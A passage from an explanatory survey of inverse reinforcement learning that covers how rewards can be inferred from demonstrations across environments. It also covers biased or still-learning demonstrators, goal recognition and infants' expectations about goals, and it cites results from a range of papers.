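Making the reward also depend on where the agent lands would fix this example, but it introduces another ambiguity. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands directly right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these landings. Another might give −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If leftward landings get the same numbers with the signs reversed, and landings straight up or down get 0, the two rewards fit exactly the same behaviour. On a dry grid, where every step lands where it should, the first reward sends the agent right and the second sends it left.

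A change in the discount factor, γ, causes a similar problem. Suppose the learned reward is 90 points too high for entering a room and 100 points too low for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the two errors cancel for an agent that leaves one step after entering. A helper that plans with γ = 0.8 overvalues the same detour by 10 points.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics of two environments differ at all, even in one situation, some rewards that fit the first environment are as wrong as possible in the second. Their result depends on allowing errors of any size. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) bound the rewards and prove that a reward learned from a single expert carries over, approximately, to environments close enough to the original. An observer who knows in advance how much more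 a person could value one thing than another has already ruled out the worst cases.

### Moving the walls

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability occurs when different rewards would produce the same behaviour in every possible environment. In their setting, where reward depends only on the situation, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change behaviour. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This ambiguity doesn't need to be resolved because it doesn't affect any choice. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when different rewards produce the same behaviour in the environments tried so far, but not in every possible environment. A well-chosen experiment can remove it.

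In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on square y, which lies on the way. Moving the walls so that y is no longer on the way to x shows that the agent values y too. Another arrangement shows how much, because the agent goes to y instead of x once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

An experimenter who could completely redesign the environment would need few experiments, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. The experimenter first finds the best and worst situations by having the agent choose between pairs, as in a knockout tournament. For each remaining situation, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which the agent switches to the gamble determine that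 situation's reward relative to those two.

When they can change only the maze's walls, Amin and Singh choose the layout guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining possible rewards, whatever the agent does. They tested this approach on a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10 points, five worth 1 point and the rest worth nothing. Even the best of 1,300 methods that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points.

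*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a helper that works for the same person on many tasks. Each task has a known reward, such as points for parallel parking. The person also has concerns that apply across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers, which the helper has to learn. Her behaviour maximises the sum of the two, so the helper can use the known reward to measure the unknown concerns. If she stays somewhere when the task gives a reward of −0.5 for staying, being there is worth at least 0.5 to her.

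When the helper can set the tasks, each task halves the range of possible rewards for every situation. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, about ten tasks are enough to estimate each one to within 0.001. The number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of situations, because each "demonstration" in this model shows what the person would do in all of them, which is far more than an observer sees by watching her do a task once.

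When the helper doesn't choose the tasks, it proposes a behaviour for each one, and the person demonstrates only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. The helper keeps track of the region of rewards that are still possible and acts as if the rewards at its centre were the true ones. Each mistake lets it cut away about half the region. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most of order d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown reward values, and that no algorithm can guarantee better than order d log(1/ε). If the person's demonstrations are single recorded trajectories instead of whole policies, the upper bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

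The helper may never learn the reward, though. If it keeps getting the same task, it copies the first demonstration and makes no further mistakes. It can therefore do well on familiar tasks while knowing very little about what the demonstrator wants.

### How different two environments must be

Few observers can design the environments they watch, and a more practical question is whether two given ones differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer it for two experts who share a reward and maximise it plus a bonus for entropy. The expert's policy π₁ in the first environment restricts the reward to the form

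r(s, a) = λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′)

where λ is the weight on the entropy bonus and v₁ can be any function of the situation. It plays the same role as the potential Φ, with one free number per situation. The second environment gives the same formula with its own π₂, T₂, γ₂ and v₂.

Because the reward is the same, the two right-hand sides must be equal, which gives one linear equation for every pair of a situation and an action. With N situations, the unknowns are the 2N values of v₁ and v₂. Behaviour can never reveal a constant added to the reward, so at most 2N − 1 of the equations can be independent. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2N − 1 of them are. The number of independent equations is the rank of a matrix built only from the dynamics and the discount factors, so a researcher can run this test before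 collecting any demonstrations.

Modest differences between environments or experts can be enough to pass the test. For example, a 100-square grid where moves go astray 20% of the time passes when paired with the same grid at 40%. A single grid also passes with two experts who discount the future at different rates.

Some rewards can't be identified from any number of experts, because they depend on things that nobody's actions affect. A person who likes sunshine, for example, gets the same amount of it whatever she does, so her preference can't be inferred from her actions. A helper that also can't change the weather doesn't need to know her preference. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker test for transfer to one particular new environment. The test succeeds if watching another expert there would add no information about the reward. On a windy grid with 400 situations, watching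 four experts in different winds was enough to plan well under any mix of winds, although the reward remained unidentified.

Knowing what the reward can depend on makes it much easier to identify. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, also with 400 situations, the test required a rank of 799, but two environments gave only 552. When the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and new investment), the same two environments were enough to identify it exactly.

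### Why passing the test is not enough

The rank test assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example that passes the test but can still lead a learner to conclude the opposite of the truth. Their example amounts to a room with a light that is either on or off and a panel with two buttons, A and B. The demonstrator likes the light on. In one building, the buttons do nothing, and the light always has a 75% chance of being off at the next step. In another building, that chance is 25%, except that pressing A when the light is off raises it by a small amount β.

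The pair passes the test for any β above zero. But a reward under which she likes the dark fits the first building perfectly and the second almost perfectly. With β at 0.01 and the example's discount factor of 0.9, she presses B in the dark about 50.2% of the time if she likes light and 49.8% if she likes darkness. An observer would need to see about 50,000 presses to tell which she likes. In a third building, where the buttons work, a helper that inferred the wrong reward would keep switching the light off.

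The remedy is to replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of degree. If we picture the flat set of rewards that fit each environment as a line, the lines for two environments cross at the true reward. With limited data, each line widens into a band. If the lines cross at a narrow angle, the overlap between the bands extends far from the crossing, and the learner may infer any reward in it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound on the transfer error that is proportional to 1 / sin²(θ/2), where θ is the relevant angle between the two sets. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound.

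The constants in the bound are large and describe the worst case. In a simulated grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The learned reward worked better under new dynamics when the winds were stronger, as the theory predicts. The experiment used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert.

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the situation, not on the action. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that one environment is then enough if the matrix P − I has rank N − 1, where P holds the transition probabilities averaged over the expert's choices and I is the identity matrix. They also argue that large environments nearly always meet this condition. The condition can't be sufficient as stated, because the building with the dead buttons meets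 it and her behaviour there reveals nothing. Rolland and colleagues cite a sounder condition, which compares the effects of different actions, and dead buttons fail it. The assumption also means that the reward can't express a liking for a way of doing things, such as rinsing fruit for the ritual of it.

### Choosing where to watch next

If demonstrations are hard to get but the setting is easy to change, a learner can choose a new setting for each demonstration. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) uses mazes with three goal squares and some squares of lava. In a fixed maze the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so repeated demonstrations never reveal the other two. The paper's method keeps a probability distribution over rewards. For each candidate maze, it finds the best plan under that distribution and estimates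 how far the plan would fall short of one made knowing the true reward. The expert then demonstrates in the maze with the largest expected shortfall. In the paper's illustration, one demonstration in each of three mazes was enough to locate all the goals and most of the lava.

That method came without a guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give one for a related method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features and consider small changes to the weights. Some changes would alter the expert's behaviour in a given environment, and the more they would alter it, the fewer demonstrations the learner needs to detect them. Other changes would not affect the behaviour, either because they amount to potential shaping or because they affect only places the expert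 can't reach. The directions of change that do affect behaviour make up that environment's identifiable subspace. Together, the subspaces for all the available environments cover everything the learner could ever find out from them.

The method starts with a warm-up in which the expert demonstrates in each environment, because the learner needs a rough estimate of the reward before it can judge which environments are informative. It then tracks how precise its estimate is in each direction and picks the environment that would add the most information where the estimate is least precise. After n rounds, the worst shortfall across the available environments is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithms, so doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the error. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. An environment outside the set may have an additional error that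 no amount of data removes. For example, if the kitchen is at the end of the lit corridor in every available building, the learner still can't determine what to do in a building where it isn't.

One set of tests used random environments with 20 situations and 5 actions. Each method got 100 demonstrations, and the researchers then tested the result in 1,000 new environments. The numbers are worst-case shortfalls multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the "evenly different" sets, every pair of training environments differed by a similar amount, while in the "unevenly different" sets, some were near duplicates and others were distinct from the rest.

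| How the learner got its demonstrations | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment with the largest expected shortfall | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, learning a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying the behaviour | 15.05 | 20.01 |

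In sets where the environments differ evenly, most of the gain comes from using several environments, and selecting them carefully adds little. Careful selection matters more when many of the environments are redundant. The last two rows are some evidence against the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning, that a reward carries over to new dynamics better than a policy does. With one training environment, the learned reward did worse than copying the demonstrations.

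The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a set of 100 random mazes, where active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that taking turns reached with 100. This result is for the version without a warm-up, which the guarantee does not cover. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The active rule often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The model assumes that an expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally valuable. A real person might instead sit down or complain, and the learner would misread either response.

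Villin and colleagues' result depends in part on the assumption that the learner knows which features the reward can depend on and how noisy the expert's choices are. If the assumed noise level is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but with an extra error that grows as the expert departs further from the model. A demonstrator whose mistakes follow an unknown pattern makes the goal more ambiguous. All the experts in their experiments were simulated and followed the assumed rule exactly. Even then, they used 20 demonstrations for a maze of 49 squares, which is more than "few-shot" usually means.

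Outside the laboratory, an observer may not have to set up different environments. Rolland and colleagues note that observing one person in a changing environment works as well as observing several people in different ones, provided that what she wants stays the same and she adapts to the changes. For the woman in the corridor, it would be enough if electricians lit the right-hand side one week and left the left side dark. If she still goes left, that week is stronger evidence that she wants to reach the kitchen than the thousand mornings before it. The observer still can't tell whether she goes there for the coffee or the company until a morning when the kitchen has only one of them.

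## Demonstrators who are biased, mistaken or still learning

Changing the lights in the corridor reveals the woman's goal because she fairly reliably picks the corridor that fits it. But if she wants to reach the kitchen and turns towards the light out of habit, or mistakes the store room for the kitchen, the observer may watch her in a hundred buildings and learn very little about what she wants, despite learning a lot about her habits.

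Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour is compatible with any goal unless the observer assumes something about the mistakes people make. They consider this ambiguity worse than the one Amin and Singh describe, because further experiments may not remove it.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann begin by splitting a person into two parts. The reward function R holds what she wants. The planner p is a rule that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all her skill, habits and biases. Applying the planner to her reward function gives her behaviour, π = p(R). Boltzmann rationality is one possible planner. The observer has to infer both p and R from π alone. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already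 knows π completely, so further watching would add nothing.

Every reward function fits every policy, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always return the same policy. Such a planner would be odd, but we can't rule it out from the behaviour.

Suppose a woman makes two choices a day. In the shop, she buys apples instead of biscuits. At her desk, where a colleague has left a biscuit tin open, she eats a biscuit instead of her apple. Most people would say she would rather eat fruit but gives in when biscuits are within reach. That explanation and four others follow.

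| Her reward | Her planner | What a helper would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for fruit, 0 for biscuits | Takes the better option in the shop and the sweeter one at her desk | Put the tin away |
| 0 for everything | Indifferent: follows this policy whatever the reward | Anything |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | Leave both choices as they are |
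| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | Reverse both choices |
| −1 for fruit, 0 for biscuits | Takes the worse option in the shop and the sweeter one at her desk | Fill her basket with biscuits |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs with an indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy planner degenerate. All five explanations predict the same behaviour, so more data can't show which is correct, although they imply very different ways to help.

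Regret is the usual measure of how much a person loses when a helper chooses wrongly. It is the difference between the best total reward she could have had and the total she gets. If rewards range from −1 to 1, each choice between fruit and biscuits can add at most 2 to her regret, so the day's two choices can add at most 4. If fruit is worth −1 to her and biscuits 1, a helper that gives her fruit both times causes the full regret of 4. A helper that tosses a coin each time has an expected regret of 2, and this stays the same if the two values are swapped.

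No strategy can guarantee regret below half the maximum. For the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, the helper's regret under that reward and its regret under the negative of that reward always add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them must be at least half the gap. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. In the biscuit example, an observer who knows everything the woman does, but assumes nothing about her planner, can't guarantee a better result than a coin flip.

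### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing the simplest explanation favours absurd ones, such as a planner that ignores its input. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question.

Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy is 1,000 bits long. Any planner and reward that explain the policy will produce it when the planner is applied to the reward. If the code for applying it takes 10 bits, the pair must be at least 990 bits long, or together they would make a shorter program for the policy. The indifferent pair, "Ignore the reward and follow this policy", takes the 1,000 bits of the policy and perhaps 20 more, which is within 30 bits of the shortest explanation possible. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs come similarly close. The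 sensible pair must also include which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. If this brings it to 1,200 bits, a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit makes it 2¹⁸⁰ times less likely than the indifferent pair.

There is only informal support for the conjecture that a sensible account of someone's wants and mistakes is long. In one known bias, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much she will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of her would have to include the size of each effect and why they differ. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice between gambles is rational after hearing an argument. This suggests that separating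 her wants from her mistakes takes information that her behaviour doesn't contain.

The hardest part of the argument to answer would hold even if the conjecture were false. Reversing the signs in both halves of the sensible pair gives the explanation in the last row of the table, in which she dislikes fruit and shops badly. This adds only a few bits to the program, so a preference for short programs can't distinguish a person from someone who wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

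### Questioning the premises

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone who already knew the sensible pair of planner and reward could design a language in which that pair is written "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a language in which basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign, take short programs. A more modest change, giving the language short words for "want", "temptation" and "slip", seems promising. It would work by building human judgement into the prior, which is close to what they recommend.

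Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but it would not exclude a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

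The assumption that the observer sees only behaviour is easier to give up. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. These explanations give her exactly opposite rewards. If we could read the procedure she follows, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad.

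Examining the procedure a demonstrator uses to choose her actions helps us infer her goals only if we know which part of it represents, for example, her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and treating it as sincere assumes something about how she turns goals into actions.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this with David Hume's point that no description of what is the case settles what ought to be.

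Stuart Russell has questioned how much this matters in practice. When Garry Kasparov won a game against the Deep Blue computer in 1997, nobody supposed that he had been trying to lose. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he himself had sometimes tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and won by accident. The context distinguishes the two cases, and an AI system has to learn from somewhere what the context means.

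Armstrong later proposed that language models could supply the missing assumptions, because their training text contains many examples of people explaining one another's behavior. He gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a scenario in which Kasparov made a weak queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3's answer was yes. When Armstrong changed the opponent to a young daughter whom Kasparov was encouraging to play, the answer was that he more likely wanted her to enjoy the game.

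Both stories follow familiar scripts, so the answers are better evidence that GPT-3 had learned common assumptions than that it could apply them to strange behaviour. Armstrong raised a different worry, about grounding: a language model works with descriptions, and one that writes sensibly about "human flourishing" may still not use the phrase to refer to the same things in the world as we do. Nobody has defined the phrase for every future situation. And if cultures disagree about what counts as a mistake, the training text contains that disagreement, so someone still has to choose between the assumptions.

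### Helping someone do better than they do

A helper that only has to do as well as the woman could copy her without deciding which explanation is right. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers helpers that should do better than the people they learn from. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thinks even this version of the problem is far from solved.

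Such a system is hard to train. Developers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfect predictor would only repeat what the woman does, including having the biscuit. To do better, the system needs an error model that separates behaviour worth keeping from behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this "the main affair". Developers can't use accuracy to train the error model, because every row of the biscuit table is equally accurate. Asking what the brain is built to optimise doesn't help much, since the most likely principled answer is reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by what they want.

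Christiano grants that simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving. He doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences are much wider. His argument isn't a formal proof, and a good enough account of human psychology might resolve the problem he raises. But the argument applies however much data the observer has, so a shortage of demonstrations can't be the only problem.

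### A donut on the way to the café

Some errors are regular enough to describe mathematically. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who give in to temptation and people who have false beliefs. It represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where a higher k means a more impatient person. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. She also prefers $110 in 31 days (worth about $3.44 today) to $100 in 30 days (about $3.23), but when the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

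In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way, even though another branch of the shop was nearer to where she started. Suppose, with invented distances, that the near branch is two steps from her start, the far branch is three, and the café is five, so the café is two steps past the far branch. Suppose also that a donut is worth 10, the café meal is worth 24, and k = 1.

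- At the start, the near branch is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3 to her, the far branch 10/4 = 2.5 and the café 24/6 = 4, so she heads for the café.
- At the door of the far branch, the donut is worth 10 and the café 24/3 = 8, so she goes in.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality sees someone walk further than necessary to get donuts and concludes that she prefers donuts and is careless. An observer who knows about the discounting can work out from the same walk roughly how much she values the café. If it were worth less than 20 to her, she would have gone to the near branch, and if it were worth more than 30, she would have walked on. The café is therefore worth between two and three times as much to her as a donut.

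In practice the observer doesn't know that she discounts in this way. Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer her preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness together. After three episodes in which someone chose donuts twice and the café once, their algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. A probability not much better than even seems reasonable after only three choices. It rises if the observer thinks very random behaviour is unlikely.

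Allowing for more kinds of error also makes behaviour more ambiguous. Suppose Beth takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop because she knows she would give in if she passed it. If that route leads towards a noodle shop that is closed today, an observer could also think that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. Her walk is evidence that she likes noodles only if she believed the shop was open.

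The researchers also asked 120 people, who had already seen two episodes suggesting a preference for the café, to rate explanations for walks like these. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth. This supports the idea that people use an error model of this general kind, but it doesn't show that the model is correct about what Alice wants. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value as her real preference. That is a normative assumption that her behaviour doesn't settle, and someone who thinks her real preference is what she wants at the shop door would disagree with it.

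### How wrong the model can be

Any model of a demonstrator's errors will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate work out which departures from the observer's assumptions are harmless, provided the observer knows the demonstrator's complete policy. Their looser standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, while the stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

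| What the observer assumes | When the best policies still come out right | When the whole ranking still comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| The person chooses perfectly | Only if she does | Almost never, even if she does |
| Boltzmann rationality | If she takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | If only the assumed β is wrong |
| Reward plus a bonus for entropy | No simple condition | If only the assumed weight on entropy is wrong |

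The looser condition for Boltzmann rationality covers a wide range of people, which partly explains why the assumption works as often as it does. It doesn't cover Alice, because at the door of the donut shop she usually fails to take the action that is best by her undiscounted values. It also doesn't cover a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day.

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the demonstrator and the observer agree about the dynamics, but a demonstrator with a false belief, such as thinking a closed shop is open, plans with different ones. Skalse and Abate also prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the dynamics or the discount factor, inference fails badly for some rewards. On their error scale from 0 to 1, no limit below 0.5 can be guaranteed, and at 0.5 two rewards are nearly unrelated. This worst-case result relies on the same unlimited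 shaping terms as their result about moving to a new building, so it doesn't show that a small false belief usually causes this much error.

They also show that no continuous model of behaviour can guarantee that a small error in the observed policy leads to only a small error in the reward. Their counterexamples involve people who are almost indifferent to everything. An observer who can assume that the person cares a fair amount about something may be able to rule out these cases.

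A bias can help an observer who models it correctly, as it helped the observer who saw Alice stop for a donut. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues compared rational and biased people in three environments, giving the observer the right model in each case. Some kinds and amounts of irrationality made the inferred reward more accurate than rational behaviour did. A rational person may act in the same way under many different rewards, while a short-sighted person's actions change with the reward. The researchers also prove that behaviour under some biases can carry arbitrarily more information about the reward than rational behaviour does.

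Their conclusion is encouraging, since learning how people go wrong is probably easier than making them rational. But it depends on modeling those mistakes correctly. Skalse and Abate note that the same study found large errors when the model was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved.

### People who are still finding out what they like

A person's mistakes may also change as she learns. Someone new to a film service tries several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers best, so her early choices don't reflect that preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner who sees how rewarding her actions are and an observer who sees only the actions. What the observer can find out about the learner's preferences depends on how she learns.

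The demonstrator may be a no-regret learner, meaning that her average shortfall compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find her best option simply by predicting that she most wants whatever she chose last time. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from following this prediction is at most 1 more than the demonstrator's total loss while learning.

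Suppose a viewer watches thrillers every night. She has no regret whether she likes only thrillers or likes every genre equally, so her choices don't show which is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can guarantee to recover how much she likes the other options, however long it observes her. A helper may therefore not know what to choose for her on an evening when no thrillers are available.

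Alternatively, she may choose by the Boltzmann rule, using her current estimate of each reward, with her estimates gradually becoming accurate. The observer can then infer the differences in reward from how often she picks each option. If she has picked thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%, and β = 1, thrillers are worth ln(70/20) ≈ 1.25 more to her than comedies, and comedies ln(20/10) ≈ 0.69 more than documentaries. Her early exploration distorts these frequencies, but the distortion shrinks as she makes more choices. If her total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the average error per choice goes to zero.

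The guarantee applies only after she has tried every option at least once, and it weakens if she picks some very rarely. The observer must also know β. These results are theorems without experiments, and they describe what happens over a long history, whereas after three or four evenings the observer may have seen only exploration.

### Several people who each know a part

The observer may have demonstrations from many people, none of them expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid modelling how each person makes mistakes. Their method requires only a declared upper limit, ε, on how far each person's total reward falls short of the best possible. It discards every reward function under which anyone would fall short by more than their limit.

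In the biscuit table, if we assume that the woman falls at most 1 point a day short of the best she could do, we rule out the anti-greedy explanation, which puts her 2 points short. The other four remain possible, including the one in which she dislikes fruit. A limit is a weaker assumption than a fully specified planner, so it rules out fewer explanations.

Adding demonstrators helps when their strengths differ. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards can be nearly right even if nobody comes close to the best behaviour, provided that, for each badly wrong reward, at least one person's declared limit on their shortfall rules it out. These limits must be close to the true shortfalls, because a limit that is too generous leaves wrong rewards in place and one that is too strict may rule out the true reward.

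The researchers tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew about one portal and otherwise took the ordinary route. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward, where 0 is perfect. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gives high rewards to places that demonstrators visit often, and most of these demonstrators took the longer route.

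A second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool properly. The researchers measured how often the learned scores were higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one. Guessing would give 50%. The new method's result rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

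A constant reward, which would mean that nobody cares about anything, fits any limit on how far demonstrators fall short, because every behaviour scores equally well under it. To rule it out, Kim and colleagues choose, from the remaining rewards, the one that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be worse. This again requires a judgement that doesn't come from the demonstrators' behaviour. The grid test also used 100 recorded walks from each demonstrator, far more than a helper would see in a few visits to someone's kitchen.

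### Learning one person's habits

If a bias is a stable habit, an observer can learn it from earlier occasions when he knew the person's goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone whose grocery shop lies to the north-east of her home and whose workplace lies to the south-east. Going east first is an efficient start to either trip, so a recogniser based only on efficiency can't distinguish them. But she always walks to the shop via a park to the north, so when she sets off east she is probably going to work.

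GRAIL takes a list of possible goals and demonstrations labelled with each. It trains one imitation policy per goal, then compares a new, unfinished path with what each policy would have done and picks the goal whose policy matches best. The researchers built a version of the park example in a small grid with two goals, and gave each method the first 20 to 40% of each path. All three variants of GRAIL identified every goal correctly. A recogniser that had learned efficient routes by reinforcement learning scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect, which is no better than chance.

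In another test, the demonstrators kept making pointless turns on the spot. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, the simplest variant, which clones behaviour directly, scored 0.84 against 0.57 for the efficient-route recogniser. When the demonstrators took the shortest path, cloning scored 0.79 and the recogniser 0.87. Assuming rationality therefore helps when the demonstrators are rational, because the assumption substitutes for data.

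GRAIL needs little data for a task this small. Its cloning variant used seven demonstrations per goal, which is within the few-shot range. GRAIL avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because someone has already labelled each demonstration with its goal. It can recognise where she is going without determining whether the park is a bias or part of what she wants.

A helper planning a new route for her would have to decide why she goes through the park. If she enjoys it, the new route should include some trees. The helper should show her the short cut if she goes that way only because she has never tried another. Elhadad and colleagues kept the list of goals and the dynamics fixed and used biases they had designed themselves, so their results don't extend to a neighbourhood where the park is closed or to an errand that isn't on the list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' short-sighted planner has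 a better chance of handling a new layout, because it makes a new plan there.

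## Prior knowledge that makes a few demonstrations enough

GRAIL could recognise a goal from seven demonstrations because someone had already listed the possible goals. An observer without such a list has to rely on its own expectations about what people want, and the number of demonstrations it needs depends on how strong and accurate those expectations are.

Suppose each demonstration multiplies the odds of the true goal against every other candidate by 7.4, as one step in the corridor does. Three demonstrations then multiply those odds by about 400. If the observer started with 1,000 equally likely goals, the true one now has a probability of 400 / (400 + 999), or 29%. If it started with nearly all its belief spread evenly over 20 goals, including the true one, the probability is about 95%.

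Often several candidate goals fit the demonstrations equally well, and then the choice between them depends entirely on the prior. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, give the example of someone who moves a triangle to a spot between a circle and a square. She may want it to the right of the circle and left of the square, near both shapes, or just near the square. If the shapes start in different positions, a helper would have to act differently for each of these goals.

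The observer's expectations can be built in by its designers, learned from other tasks, or inherent in the language it uses to write goals down.

### What infants expect

Infants seem to have some of these expectations before they can talk. In a 1998 study described in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), Amanda Woodward showed 5- and 9-month-olds a hand that kept reaching for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear, even though that movement was more like the earlier ones. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of surprise.

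While the toys stayed in place, someone who wanted the ball and someone who wanted whatever was on the left would have reached the same way. The infants could not have learned from the reaches which goal was right, so they must already have expected people to want objects more than places. This does not show whether they were born with that expectation or learned it in their first few months.

Infants also expect agents to act efficiently. In a 1995 study by Gergely and colleagues, 12-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle. When the obstacle was gone, they were surprised if the small circle still jumped. Infants who had seen it jump with nothing in the way from the start did not expect it to act efficiently, so a few examples were enough to cancel the assumption for that one agent.

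The Baby Intuitions Benchmark turns studies like these into a test for machines. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, in which a simple shape moves around a grid seen from above, and then a test trial with either an expected or an unexpected ending. In the preference task, the shape goes to the same one of two objects in all eight familiarisation trials, and that object stays in roughly the same place. The two objects then swap places. In the expected ending, the shape goes to the same object in its new place, and in the unexpected ending, it takes the familiar path to the other object. A system passes if it gives the unexpected ending a higher surprise score, so guessing scores 50%, and a system that has only learned the path scores below that.

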